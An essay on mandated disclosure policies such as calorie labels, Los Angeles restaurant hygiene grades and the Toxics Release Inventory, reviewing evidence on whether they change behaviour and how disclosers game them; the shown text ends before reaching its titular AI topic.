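# Targeted Transparency Mandates: Their Track Record and What It Implies for Disclosing Decisions Delegated to AI

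## How mandated disclosure is meant to work

Targeted transparency is a legal duty to publish specified facts in a standard form, in order to change a specified behaviour. Familiar examples are the nutrition panel on a packet of biscuits and the quarterly accounts of a listed company. The law behind the panel requires the manufacturer (the discloser) to print the amount of sugar, but does not limit how much sugar the biscuits contain. It relies on users to act on the figure. A user is anyone who might act on what the discloser publishes, including customers, investors, workers, voters, journalists and regulators.

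The term "targeted transparency" comes from Fung, Graham and Weil's *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of eighteen such policies. In their account, such a law states its purpose, specifies who must disclose which facts, sets the format and place of publication, and provides some means of enforcement.

Freedom-of-information laws have a looser aim. The US act of 1966 lets anyone request records the government already holds, on the premise that openness is good in itself. Fifteen years after it passed, 82% of requests came from businesses and 1% from individuals or public interest groups, according to *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*, the second chapter of the same book.

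Under voluntary reporting, firms choose which facts to disclose and have a strong incentive to leave out bad news. Some economists argue that a mandate only adds cost, because good producers will advertise their quality and buyers should assume the worst of firms that don't. That argument requires buyers to notice what is missing and judge its importance. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) responds that consumers often lack the baseline knowledge to compare products, and that firms stay silent when disclosure costs them more than it returns.

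Direct regulation specifies what a firm must do, and a tax sets the cost of a bad practice. A disclosure mandate gives the firm a vaguer signal, because the firm must infer it from users' behaviour, and both firms and users remain free to do nothing. Weil and colleagues therefore prefer a ban where uneven responses would leave people exposed to an unacceptable hazard, such as mercury in food.

American legislators adopted mandated disclosure piecemeal, usually after a crisis. Congress required accurate labels on packaged food in 1906, and financial reports from listed companies in 1933 and 1934, after the stock market crash. Rules on workplace chemicals and toxic emissions followed in the 1980s. Fung, Graham and Weil searched the Code of Federal Regulations for 1996 to 2005 and found 133 final rules that met their definition. Almost a quarter concerned finance and about 23% consumer products.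 Food and drugs each accounted for about 15%, the environment for about 7% and the workplace for about 5%. There were fewer separate schemes than rules because many of the rules amended older ones. A 2003 rule, for instance, added trans fats to the existing nutrition label. International bodies also took up the idea. In 1996, the International Monetary Fund set disclosure requirements for countries seeking access to international capital markets (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002, *The Political Economy of Transparency*).

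### The action cycle

Fung and colleagues call the path from publication to improvement the action cycle. The discloser publishes information, and users see it, understand it and choose differently. The discloser then notices the change, works out the reason for it and alters its conduct in a way that serves the purpose of the law. If any step fails, the later ones do not follow.

Users tend to act on information when it helps with something they already want, reaches them when they are deciding, and makes sense to them. American rules on hazardous workplace chemicals do badly on these counts. Since 1983 employers have had to provide technical data sheets on each substance, but one study found that workers understood only about 60% of the contents. Even workers who understand everything may have no better job to go to and no way to make their employer switch chemicals. Information can also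 arrive too late. US law requires large employers to give sixty days' notice of a plant closure, but management has made its decision long before then, and Fung and colleagues rate the rule ineffective.

The discloser's half of the cycle can fail too. Carmakers take three or four years to design a model, so they cannot respond quickly when buyers turn away from cars that roll over easily. A cereal company may blame a rival's advertising when its sales fell because of the sugar content listed on its packet. Even a complete cycle can fail to achieve the policy's goal. Shoppers may read the label and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, so their risk of heart disease does not fall. In Fung and colleagues' terms, the label then has an effect but is not effective.

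Disclosers sometimes act before any user does. One reason is fear of embarrassment. Before American manufacturers filed their first public reports on toxic emissions, executives of some large companies had already promised cuts of up to 90%. Another reason is that a mandate can force an organisation to measure something it had never measured. Many factories had no system for adding up their emissions until the law required a total, and some chief executives, who had to sign the reports, said they were considering the total for the first time. Researchers who look only for a change among users will miss both effects.

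The American systems scientist Donella Meadows gave a general account of why this can work in her 1999 essay *Leverage Points*. She ranked twelve places to intervene in a system and put the structure of information flows (who learns what, and when) sixth, above subsidies, taxes and standards. A new information flow delivers feedback where it did not reach before, which gives somebody a reason to act without changing any price or rule. Her examples include toxic-release reporting, but the best known is a story she heard about identical Dutch houses, some with the electricity meter in the basement and others with it in the front hall, where the residents saw it every day. The houses with meters in the hall used about 30% less electricity. The story is an anecdote, and the residents paid their own bills. Mandated disclosure is usually harder to make work, since the people who receive the information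 are seldom the people who must change.

### How users press disclosers

A discloser can face pressure from individual choices, from the public or investors, or from legal claims. Individual choice is the simplest, as when a buyer sees a poor safety rating and picks another car. It requires an alternative, so a hygiene grade has little effect on choice in a town with one restaurant.

Public and investor pressure can work even if not every user reads the data, because environmental groups, newspapers and financial analysts read it for them, then campaign, publish or sell shares. These intermediaries matter most where the data is too technical for lay readers, though they may have their own aims.

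Published facts can serve as evidence in legal challenges. Since 1975 US banks have had to disclose whom they lend to for home purchases, and the data now cover race, sex, income and neighbourhood. Few borrowers look at the data, but community groups use them to challenge a bank's record when it wants to merge with another, because regulators must then consider how well it has served poorer areas. Fung and colleagues found that banks paid close attention to the data during mergers but little day to day. Some laws also let people claim compensation when a firm fails to disclose. For example, a firm that closes a plant without the required notice owes its workers back pay for the missing days.

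All three routes depend on leverage, the ability to make another party worse off by leaving, refusing, voting, suing or organising. The lending groups had leverage because a merger needed approval, but most workers with a chemical data sheet had none.

A discloser under pressure may also find an easier response than improving. Gaming means improving the published figure without improving what it measures. Some factories cut their reported pollution by changing how they estimated it, and a hospital can lower its published death rate by avoiding the sickest patients. Leakage means moving the activity to a place, size or category that the rule does not cover. An American employer can escape the closure rule by spreading layoffs over time so that no single round reaches fifty workers. Disclosure may even make a discloser feel freer to behave badly, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

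### Why effects are often small

The user side of the cycle is a series of fractions, and fractions multiply. Take an invented label. Suppose 60% of users notice it, half of those understand it, 10% of those change their choice, and each change improves the outcome by 20%. The average gain across all users is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

Improving the label's design would have a limited effect. Even if every user noticed and fully understood the label, the gain would be only 2%, because nine in ten would behave as before. A seller who responded by improving every product by 2% would produce the same gain without any customer reading the label. Evaluations therefore need to look at sellers as well as buyers.

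US law requires calorie counts on menus at food chains with at least 20 locations, with enforcement from May 2018, and England has required them of food businesses with 250 or more employees since April 2022. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025), in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, reviewed the evidence for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of health studies. Across 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants, people who saw calorie labels selected about 11 kcal less on a 600 kcal meal, a reduction of 1.8%. The reviewers rate that evidence as high-certainty. They also found a larger drop in calories eaten, 35 kcal or 5.9%, but it comes from short laboratory studies and they have little confidence in it.

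Clarke and colleagues argue that even a reduction as small as 11 kcal a meal could matter across a population. They cite an estimate that an extra 24 kcal a day accounts for the weight gained over ten years by the English adults who gained the most. Two labelled meals a day would save nearly that much, though few people eat out so often.

Most adults surveyed in England did not notice nutrition information when eating out, even in 2022, the year calorie labelling became mandatory. *Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy* reports that the share who noticed it rose from 16.0% in 2020 to 25.8% in 2022, and the share who used it rose from 8.0% to 13.5%.

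Sellers lowered the average calories on their menus more by replacing dishes than by changing recipes. *Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets* (Essman, Burgoine and colleagues, 2025) compared the online menus of 78 English chains in September 2021 and September 2022. The average item fell from 445 to 436 kcal, or 2%. Dishes that stayed on the menu barely changed (437 kcal before, 439 after). The fall came from chains dropping dishes that averaged 458 kcal and adding ones that averaged 434. At Western fast-food outlets, the average item rose by 42 kcal. The study had no sales figures, so it counted every dish equally, however often people ordered it.

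The American pattern is similar. Grummon, Petimar and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Calorie Content of Menu Items at Large Chain Restaurants*, followed 59 chains from 2012 to 2019 and found no change in the calorie content of dishes offered throughout. Dishes introduced after labelling had about 113 fewer calories (roughly 25%) than those introduced before it. Excluding items that lasted less than a year reduced the difference to 62 calories, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

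### Separating a mandate's effect from other changes

Both menu studies compare before with after, so anything else that changed in those years could explain part of the result. Difference-in-differences addresses this by subtracting the change in a group that the rule does not cover. Suppose the average lunch falls from 500 to 480 kcal in a city that introduces labels, and from 510 to 500 kcal in a similar city without them. The first city's drop is 20 kcal, but 10 kcal of that would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the labels is 10 kcal. The two cities can start at different levels, but the method assumes that their averages would have moved in parallel without the labels, which nobody can observe directly for the period after the rule. One study in the Cochrane review used this method to compare 222 coffee shops in New York City with 94 in Boston and Philadelphia,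 and found a fall of 14.4 kcal per purchase.

A study's result can depend on its comparison group. Some chains in England also put up labels in their Scottish and Welsh outlets, so using those outlets for comparison would make the rule look weaker than it was. *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling* therefore used purchases from Scottish and Welsh outlets that did not belong to chains. It used an interrupted time series, which also accounts for the trend before the rule, and found no evidence that the rule changed the total calories people bought when eating out. However, its English total included small businesses exempt from the rule, which would dilute any effect.

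*Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy* surveyed 6,578 customers leaving English food outlets and found no significant fall in calories bought. It estimated a rise of 11 kcal, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 27 kcal to a rise of 50 kcal. That interval includes the 11 kcal fall found in the Cochrane trials, so the null result doesn't rule out an effect of that size.

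Effects can also fade. *Changes in the calorie and nutrient content of purchased fast food meals* estimated that transactions at an American fast-food franchise contained 73 fewer calories (4.7%) than they would have without labels. After nationwide labelling, though, calories per transaction rose by about 1.2 every four weeks. If that continued, the saving would disappear in under five years.

When the users of a disclosure are investors, researchers often use an event study, which measures how much a share price moves when information comes out, beyond the market's own movement. Suppose a company's shares fall 3% on the day it must publish its emissions, while the market falls 1%. If the shares normally move in step with the market, the remaining 2% is the estimated response to the news. For a company worth $5 billion, that is a loss of $100 million. The method assumes that no other news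 about the company came out that day and that investors had not already guessed the figure. If they had, the price would barely move however bad the emissions were. The fall measures only what investors expect the news to cost the company. Finding out whether the company then cuts its emissions takes data on the emissions themselves.

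## Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Fung, Graham and Weil presented restaurant hygiene grades as a model for other disclosure rules. The grade is a single letter on a card in the window, so diners see it while choosing where to eat and can read it without expertise. The evidence came from Los Angeles County, where two economists attributed a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness to the cards.

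*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions, from Seattle to South Korea, have since adopted grading. Officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the adoption debates the researchers identified. Their reanalysis found that the illness finding does not hold up.

### From inspection to letter

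In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast a three-part hidden-camera report on unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's Board of Supervisors voted for grade cards, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. The county health department already inspected restaurants at random, about twice a year, and the new rule required restaurants to post the result in the window.

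Every inspection starts at 100 points, and the inspector subtracts a set number for each violation. In 1998 inspectors subtracted 5 points for food at the wrong temperature, 5 for badly washed utensils, 3 for signs of cockroaches and 2 for a dirty but working toilet. A score of 90 to 100 earns an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Below 70, the card shows the numeric score. A restaurant whose only violations were signs of cockroaches, a dirty toilet and badly washed utensils would have lost 10 points and received an A.

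Each of the county's 88 cities could decide whether to make posting compulsory. Inspectors issued grade cards almost everywhere, so owners in cities that had not yet adopted the rule could choose whether to display them. By the end of 1998, about 80% of restaurants were in cities that required posting.

### The 2003 study

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined the county's inspection records for 1996 to 1998 with quarterly revenue from confidential sales-tax data for 13,544 restaurants. They also had data on hospital admissions for digestive disorders across California from 1995 to 1999.

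The average inspection score rose from about 75 to 90 over the three years, but the cards account for less than a third of the increase. In July 1997 the county stopped inspectors from deducting points for their overall impression of a restaurant, which added about 8 points to the average. A smaller scoring change in March 1998 added another 2.3. After allowing for both changes, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, and voluntary cards by 3.9%.

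Diners responded to the letter grades. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. When posting was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, with revenue of about $260,000 a year, an A meant nearly $15,000 more.

Where posting was voluntary, an A raised revenue by only 3.3%, and restaurants with lower grades did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that diners in these cities did not assume the worst of a restaurant without a card. News coverage had described the cards as compulsory, so diners may have thought the restaurant had not been inspected yet.

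The hospital analysis compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illness with digestive disorders that food does not cause, such as ulcers. In 1998 admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% elsewhere in the state, while other digestive admissions in Los Angeles rose by 2.9%. Using their full model, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards reduced foodborne admissions by 20%. That estimate rests on small numbers, between 309 and 431 foodborne admissions a year in the whole county.

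The two economists then worked with the county health department on a second paper, published in 2005. It covered 1993 to 2000, used a revised list of diseases and left out children under five, who often catch these infections from each other. It estimated a fall of 13.1%, which lasted through 2000. The department had also given its inspectors more training, visited some restaurants more often and done more to educate owners, so the cards were not the only change. Campaigners still use this estimate to argue for grading, as in *A, B, or C?*, a guide for local policymakers from the advocacy group CityHealth.

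### How the result came apart

Ho and colleagues came to challenge the finding while designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding King County. They had planned to use hospital admissions as a main outcome, but calculated that admissions vary so much by chance that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. They then re-examined the Los Angeles result to find out why a fall had been easy to see there.

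They extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and also collected the cases that Californian doctors and laboratories must report to health authorities. Reported cases are far more numerous than hospital admissions. From 1995 to 1999, Los Angeles averaged 1,701 laboratory-confirmed salmonella cases a year, compared with 213 hospital admissions for the disease.

The longer record included one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which struck Southern California before grading began and peaked around 1994. Five counties, including Los Angeles, reported that illnesses linked to contaminated eggs had risen by 700% to 1,782% in six years. The main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch. Producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures, and cases fell across the region for the rest of the decade. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995,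 after the rise, and the last part of the decline coincided with the new grade cards.

Orange County, next door, did not grade restaurants. Its reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people followed almost the same path:

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

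In 1998, the first year of the cards, the rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in Orange County.

Northern California had no such outbreak and therefore no recovery, so its trend did not parallel that of Los Angeles. Including it in the comparison made the recovery in Los Angeles look like an effect of grading.

Ho and colleagues tested this by applying Jin and Leslie's model to the rest of Southern California as though those counties had introduced cards in 1998, although none had changed its grading policy in those years. For Los Angeles, the model estimated effects of −0.31 for compulsory cards and −0.27 for voluntary ones. For the other counties, the estimates were −0.28 and −0.32, respectively. These effects are in logarithms, so −0.31 means a fall of about 27%. When Ho and colleagues instead used those counties as the comparison group for Los Angeles and looked only at foodborne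 illness, the effect of the cards was indistinguishable from zero.

The model also had a flaw in its construction. It let foodborne and other digestive admissions follow separate trends in Los Angeles, but forced them to share one trend in the comparison region. In reality they were moving in opposite directions. After grading began, foodborne admissions in the rest of Southern California fell by 0.19 on the log scale, while other digestive admissions rose by 0.09. With separate trends, the estimated effect is the change in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles relative to its neighbours, minus the same difference for other digestive admissions:

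(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

With a single shared trend of −0.05 for the neighbours, the model's figures become:

(−0.20 − (−0.05)) − (0.09 − (−0.05)) = −0.29

Ho and colleagues report 0.02 and −0.28, calculated from unrounded numbers. Assuming a shared trend understates how far foodborne illness fell elsewhere and misses the rise in other disorders. Both errors make the cards look effective, and together they change the estimate from no effect to a fall of about a quarter.

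Correcting this flaw alone, with the rest of California as the comparison and the original list of diseases, shrinks the estimate for compulsory cards from −0.31 to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. Adding campylobacter, another leading cause of food poisoning, to the list dilutes the salmonella outbreak's influence on the totals. The estimate then drops to −0.10 and is no longer significant. According to Ho and colleagues, the 2005 paper also failed to account for the outbreak and left out the separate trend.

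### The reply and the randomised trial

Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, partly defended their conclusion. They found that admissions in Los Angeles still fell relative to central and northern California, but accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California and that the corrected model's results were more trustworthy. They said the benefits of grading might have spilled over into neighbouring counties, which would explain the matching decline there.

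Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, gave several reasons to doubt this. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, so few people in the other counties would have eaten in Los Angeles. The decline began in 1994, four years before the cards. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants, and inspectors reached each of them only once or twice a year, so any benefit should have built up gradually and appeared first in Los Angeles. Instead, the estimated effects were the same size across Southern California within the first quarter of 1998. Spillovers on that scale would also have undermined the 2003 study, which compared places that had cards with nearby places that did not. The outbreak is a much more likely explanation, since it accounts for both the timing and the geography.

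*Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias 2020) describes a stepped-wedge trial in King County, in which every area eventually got the policy but in random order. Areas still waiting for the policy served as a comparison group for those that already had it. Handan-Nader and Ho report that the trial found no evidence of any health benefit. It had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in illnesses, but could have missed a much smaller one.

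Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings from Los Angeles, on scores and revenue. The revenue finding is the more reliable of the two because tax records do not depend on an inspector's judgement. It suggests that diners saw the cards, understood them and chose differently, as the action cycle requires.

It is harder to say whether kitchens became cleaner. Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to show that the higher scores were not just the result of generous marking. Without those data, their main remaining evidence is a 19% fall in violations involving the building itself, such as poor ventilation or broken lavatories. They argue that these are harder for inspectors to overlook because a colleague might notice the same fault on the next visit.

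### Grade inflation

Inspectors may have marked generously from the start. Inspection scores formed a smooth curve before the cards were introduced, but afterwards they had a sharp spike at 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Jin and Leslie thought the most plausible explanation was that inspectors ignored a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. By the end of 1998, about 70% of restaurants scored above 90.

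The spike was still there almost two decades later. Makofske (2017), in *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption*, examined 140,163 Los Angeles inspections from October 2014 to September 2016 and found that the most common score was 90, the lowest that earns an A. Restaurants might have been doing only the minimum needed for an A, so Makofske looked for cases where the inspector's choice determined the grade.

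For eleven types of violation, inspectors deduct either 2 or 4 points depending on severity. A restaurant that has already lost 8 points gets an A if the inspector deducts 2 more and a B if the inspector deducts 4. A restaurant that has lost only 4 gets an A either way. Restaurants whose grade was at stake were 28% to 40% more likely to get the smaller deduction, even though the cleaner restaurants should be at least as likely to get it.

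Makofske estimates that inspectors may have improved the letter in this way in as many as 5,921 inspections, which is 4.2% of the total but about 27% of those in which the choice could change the grade. Of the restaurants that got an A in this position, 68% did so only once, which would be odd if they were deliberately aiming for 90. The estimate doesn't include violations that inspectors saw but didn't write down.

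Inspectors seem to become more lenient with restaurants they know. Kovács, Lehman and Carroll (2020), in *Grade inflation in restaurant hygiene inspections*, studied 336,208 inspections of 27,119 Los Angeles restaurants by 493 inspectors between 2000 and 2010. Restaurants got higher grades when the same inspector kept returning, and their grades fell when a new inspector arrived. A one-unit rise in the logarithm of the previous inspector's visits (nearly a tripling, if the logarithm is natural) was associated with a 71% higher chance that the new inspector would downgrade the restaurant and a 10% higher chance of a customer complaint. The higher grades therefore probably did not reflect cleaner kitchens. Inspectors who knew a restaurant well were also more likely to record that they had not observed whether it complied with a rule, which avoids a deduction.

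This need not involve favouritism. Jin and another economist, Jungmin Lee, found a similar pattern in Florida. According to their abstract, reprinted in Club Troppo's *Habituation* (2014), inspectors new to a restaurant report 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than a repeat inspector does on a second visit. They attribute the gap partly to differences in strictness between inspectors and partly to fresh eyes.

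Rotating inspectors would address some of this. Makofske objects to the letter grades, because one point can be worth thousands of dollars at 90 and almost nothing at 95. Posting the score itself would spread the incentive more evenly. Los Angeles kept its letter grades but in January 2017 added a 3-point penalty for restaurants with two major violations. A restaurant with only those two violations now gets 89 points and a B, where it previously got 92 and an A.

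### New York City and the national comparison

New York City has required restaurants to post a hygiene grade of A, B or C near the entrance since July 2010 (Silver, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019, *What a Difference a Grade Makes*). The city set aside $3.2 million to introduce the scheme, increasing its food-safety budget by about 19%.

CityHealth's *Restaurant Grading* cites a survey of New Yorkers taken 18 months after the launch. Depending on the question, between 76% and 91% said that they supported the scheme, that they considered grades when choosing a restaurant and that an A made them more confident about food safety.

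Their confidence may have been misplaced. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) analysed more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found that New York's scores varied greatly from one inspector to another. A good score did little to predict how clean the restaurant would be at later inspections. In San Diego, which has graded restaurants since 1947, nearly all of them had an A, so the grade barely helped diners choose. New York's grades varied more, but the difference between an A and a B may often have been due to chance. Ho also argues that grading diverted inspectors' time from other enforcement.

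Some public-health research still supports grades. *Scores on doors* (2019) reviews the economic, ethical and legal arguments and concludes that compulsory posting could work "if done properly". The most favourable recent data come from *Foodborne Outbreak Rates Associated with Restaurant Inspection Grading and Posting* (2022), which compared American inspection agencies using national outbreak reports for 2016 to 2018. Agencies that posted results at the restaurant averaged 0.29 outbreaks per 1,000 establishments, compared with 0.7 for those that published results only online and 1.0 for those that did not publish them. Agencies that used letter grades had the lowest rates.

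The comparison covers a single period and does not follow agencies before and after they introduced grades. Agencies that post results may also have more money, better-trained inspectors or stricter rules. Outbreak counts also depend on detection. Agencies that received more complaints about illness reported more outbreaks, which could mean more sick diners or better reporting. An agency with 3,000 restaurants would expect about one outbreak at the lowest rate and three at the highest, so missing one outbreak could change its standing considerably.

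The size of the gap is another reason for caution. It implies about 70% fewer outbreaks where agencies post results at the door. If posting alone caused a drop that large, the King County trial should have shown some sign of it, since it was large enough to detect a 20% fall in illnesses.

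## The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a leak of poisonous gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people nearby. The US Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Most of the act deals with preparing for chemical accidents, but one section requires factories to report the toxic chemicals they release in ordinary operation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the reports, plant by plant, as the Toxics Release Inventory.

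That section sets no limit on releases. In The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory*, Michael Toffel and Glen Dowell, who teach management at Harvard and Cornell, call the inventory the most famous example of regulation by disclosure and say that researchers know little about whether it changes what polluters do.

### Who reports, and what

A plant must report if it belongs to a covered industry, has at least ten full-time employees and handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical in a year. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) if the plant makes or processes the chemical, and 10,000 pounds if it uses the chemical in some other way, such as cleaning metal parts. The thresholds apply to the amount handled rather than the amount released, so a plant that cleans parts with 9,000 pounds of solvent need not report, even if nearly all of it evaporates.

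The report states how many pounds the plant released to air, water and land, and how many it sent elsewhere for disposal. A 1990 law added waste that the plant recycled, treated or burned for energy. The list of chemicals has grown to more than 650, according to Teitelbaum, Mesler and Keenan (2015). The inventory began with manufacturers. In 1998 the EPA extended it to other heavily polluting industries, such as mining and electricity generation, and published those industries' first figures in 2000.

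Plants work out their own figures. The law lets them use existing data, or reasonable estimates where they have none, and does not require them to install monitors. The EPA looks for errors and can fine a plant that fails to report, but no outside auditor has to confirm the numbers.

### The fall in reported releases

According to the EPA, reported releases fell by about 43% over the inventory's first eleven years. In *Leverage Points*, Meadows wrote that emissions fell by 40% by 1990 even though there were no fines and no law against them, only information. She credited corporate shame more than public anger, and mentioned a chemical company that cut its emissions by 90% to get off a list of the ten worst polluters.

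Her date is hard to reconcile with the EPA's figure. If releases had fallen by 40% by 1990 and by 43% at the end of the decade, they would have barely fallen in between, yet she wrote that emissions kept falling. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* reports a fall of more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. Totals vary with the chemicals and industries the analyst counts, because the EPA kept adding to both.

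These figures all show a large fall in the emissions plants reported, but they do not show that disclosure caused it. There was no national record of toxic emissions before the inventory, so researchers have no earlier trend for comparison, and emissions may already have been falling. The inventory also covered large manufacturers across the whole country at once, which left no similar group outside it for comparison.

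Other policies changed in the same years. In 1990 Congress told the EPA to limit emissions of 189 toxic air pollutants, and in 1991 the agency began asking companies to voluntarily halve their releases of 17 chemicals. Meadows' phrase "just information" fits the inventory itself, but factories were also responding to ordinary rules.

Bui examined this in oil refining by linking each refinery's reported releases to confidential census data on the plant and using differences between states. She concluded that disclosure alone did not cause the fall, which she describes as a byproduct of more traditional regulation. Equipment that a refinery installs to meet a limit on one pollutant often captures others as well, so its toxic releases can fall even without disclosure. Refineries are among the most heavily regulated plants in the country, so disclosure may have mattered more in industries with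 fewer rules.

### Investors and neighbours

If the inventory changed behaviour, someone must have reacted to it, or managers must have expected someone to. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995), an event study of the first data release in June 1989, found that investors reacted quickly: firms in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value that day. Journalists were also more likely to write about firms that reported high pollution. The data therefore gave both groups new information, even though the factories were already visible to anyone.

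Konar and Cohen (1997) found in *Information As Regulation* that the firms whose shares fell most when the data came out later cut their emissions by more than other firms in their industry. This is the most direct evidence that investors' reactions led to cleaner plants, but the pattern has another possible explanation. A firm that had an unusually bad year, or overestimated its emissions in the first report, would probably lose more of its share value and then report a lower figure the next year, even without pressure from shareholders. Comparing firms with their industry peers doesn't rule this out.

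*The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compared three highly polluting industries and found that share prices responded differently to the inventory's data in each. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, matched the emissions of 25,523 plants between 1998 and 2009 with the locations and contents of newspapers, and found that plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their toxic emissions. In Campa's model, firms cut emissions because they fear coverage that would put off their customers, so the same published figure puts less pressure on a firm whose plant has no newspaper nearby.

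Neighbours have more at stake than shareholders. If they learned from the inventory that a factory was dirtier than they had thought, nearby houses should have become cheaper, and prices should have recovered as the factory cleaned up. Economists who tested this found no significant effect on house prices when reported releases fell. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain of more than 0.5%, even after a large reduction in releases. They doubted that the public could make sense of such complex data.

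Residents may already have known that they lived next to a dirty factory. Sanders disputes that households ignore the inventory, and found that when it added new data, people revised their beliefs about how polluted their area was. He quotes John Sheehan of the Adirondack Council, an environmental group in New York State, who said that the extent of the plants' pollution was news, though the pollution itself was not. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland later returned to the industries that joined the inventory in 1998. Changed beliefs can lower the price of a house without changing the factory, and residents who sell leave someone else living beside it.

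Toffel and Dowell, working with Anil Doshi, worked around the missing early records by comparing how different kinds of plant responded when the EPA expanded the list of chemicals, which forced plants to disclose releases they had previously kept to themselves. Plants close to their company's headquarters or to its other plants had better pollution trends than isolated ones, perhaps because they had more expert help or a local reputation to protect. Large plants did worse than small ones in areas with few other employers, but not in areas with many.

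Toffel and Dowell read the result for large plants as a sign that dominant firms can resist local pressure, and suggest that policymakers may need to offer such plants other incentives. A town that depends on one factory for its wages can't easily threaten it, however clear the data are. The study compares kinds of plant with each other, so it is better evidence of which plants respond to disclosure than of how much the inventory achieved overall.

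### Pounds are not harm

Even a real fall in pounds released may not make anyone safer. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, points out that an ounce of one chemical can be more toxic than ten pounds of another. It also quotes the EPA's warning, in the inventory for 1997, that releases are not exposures and that the figures alone cannot show the effect on health. The danger depends on how toxic the chemical is, whether it goes up a chimney or into a sealed well, how long it lasts, and how many people live downwind.

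An invented plant shows how the total can mislead. It releases 10,000 pounds of a mild chemical and 100 pounds of one that is 500 times as toxic per pound. Weighting each pound by its toxicity gives a risk score of

10,000 × 1 + 100 × 500 = 60,000.

The plant then changes its process, and releases 7,000 pounds of the mild chemical and 120 pounds of the toxic one. Total releases fall from 10,100 to 7,120 pounds, or 30%. The risk score becomes

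7,000 × 1 + 120 × 500 = 67,000,

a rise of 12%. A newspaper that ranked factories by weight would report an improvement.

Reporting thresholds can also make releases appear to fall more than they did. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds of solvent a year and 3,000 pounds of it escape. It cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, below the 10,000-pound threshold, and stops reporting. If the same share still escapes, releases have fallen by about 170 pounds, but the inventory shows a fall of 3,000. A plant can drop out of the data unintentionally by shrinking or becoming slightly more efficient, and a researcher who treats a missing report as zero will overstate the fall.

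Because facilities report their own releases, they can also game the inventory by choosing an estimation method that yields lower figures. Readers cannot distinguish this from a more accurate estimate that happens to be lower.

### Raw data and processed data

Some state governments circulated the inventory's raw figures for plants in their state, while others processed the data into reports and analysis that a lay reader could use. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2008) compared the results in *Information Disclosure Policy*. In states that circulated raw data, plants released fewer pounds of toxic chemicals but the risk to health barely changed, whereas the risk fell significantly in states that processed the data. Bae and colleagues conclude that simply spreading the data was ineffective, and in some cases counterproductive.

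The invented plant illustrates a possible reason. If the public sees only pounds, a manager who wants a better figure will cut the heaviest releases, which are often the cheapest to cut. Once somebody weights the figures by toxicity, the manager has to cut releases of the dangerous chemical to look better. But states choose their own policies, and those that paid for analysis may also have regulated more strictly, which could account for some of the difference.

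The EPA has since done more of this work itself. Teitelbaum and colleagues describe an online tool that lets users compare plants and companies and see which changes in their practices went with the largest cuts in emissions. Factory managers can use it as well as neighbours, for example to see how a competitor cut its releases of the same chemical.

### Moving emissions below the threshold

Greenhouse gases offer a cleaner test of emissions reporting because some of the early records exist. Since 2010, the EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required any facility that emits at least 25,000 metric tons a year to report its emissions, which the agency publishes on a searchable map. Like the inventory, the program sets no emissions limits. About 8,000 facilities report, accounting for about half of US emissions. A facility can stop reporting only after five consecutive years under 25,000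 tons or three under 15,000.

Toffel and Dowell had wondered who would put pressure on these facilities. Toxic chemicals frighten people who live nearby, but carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted.

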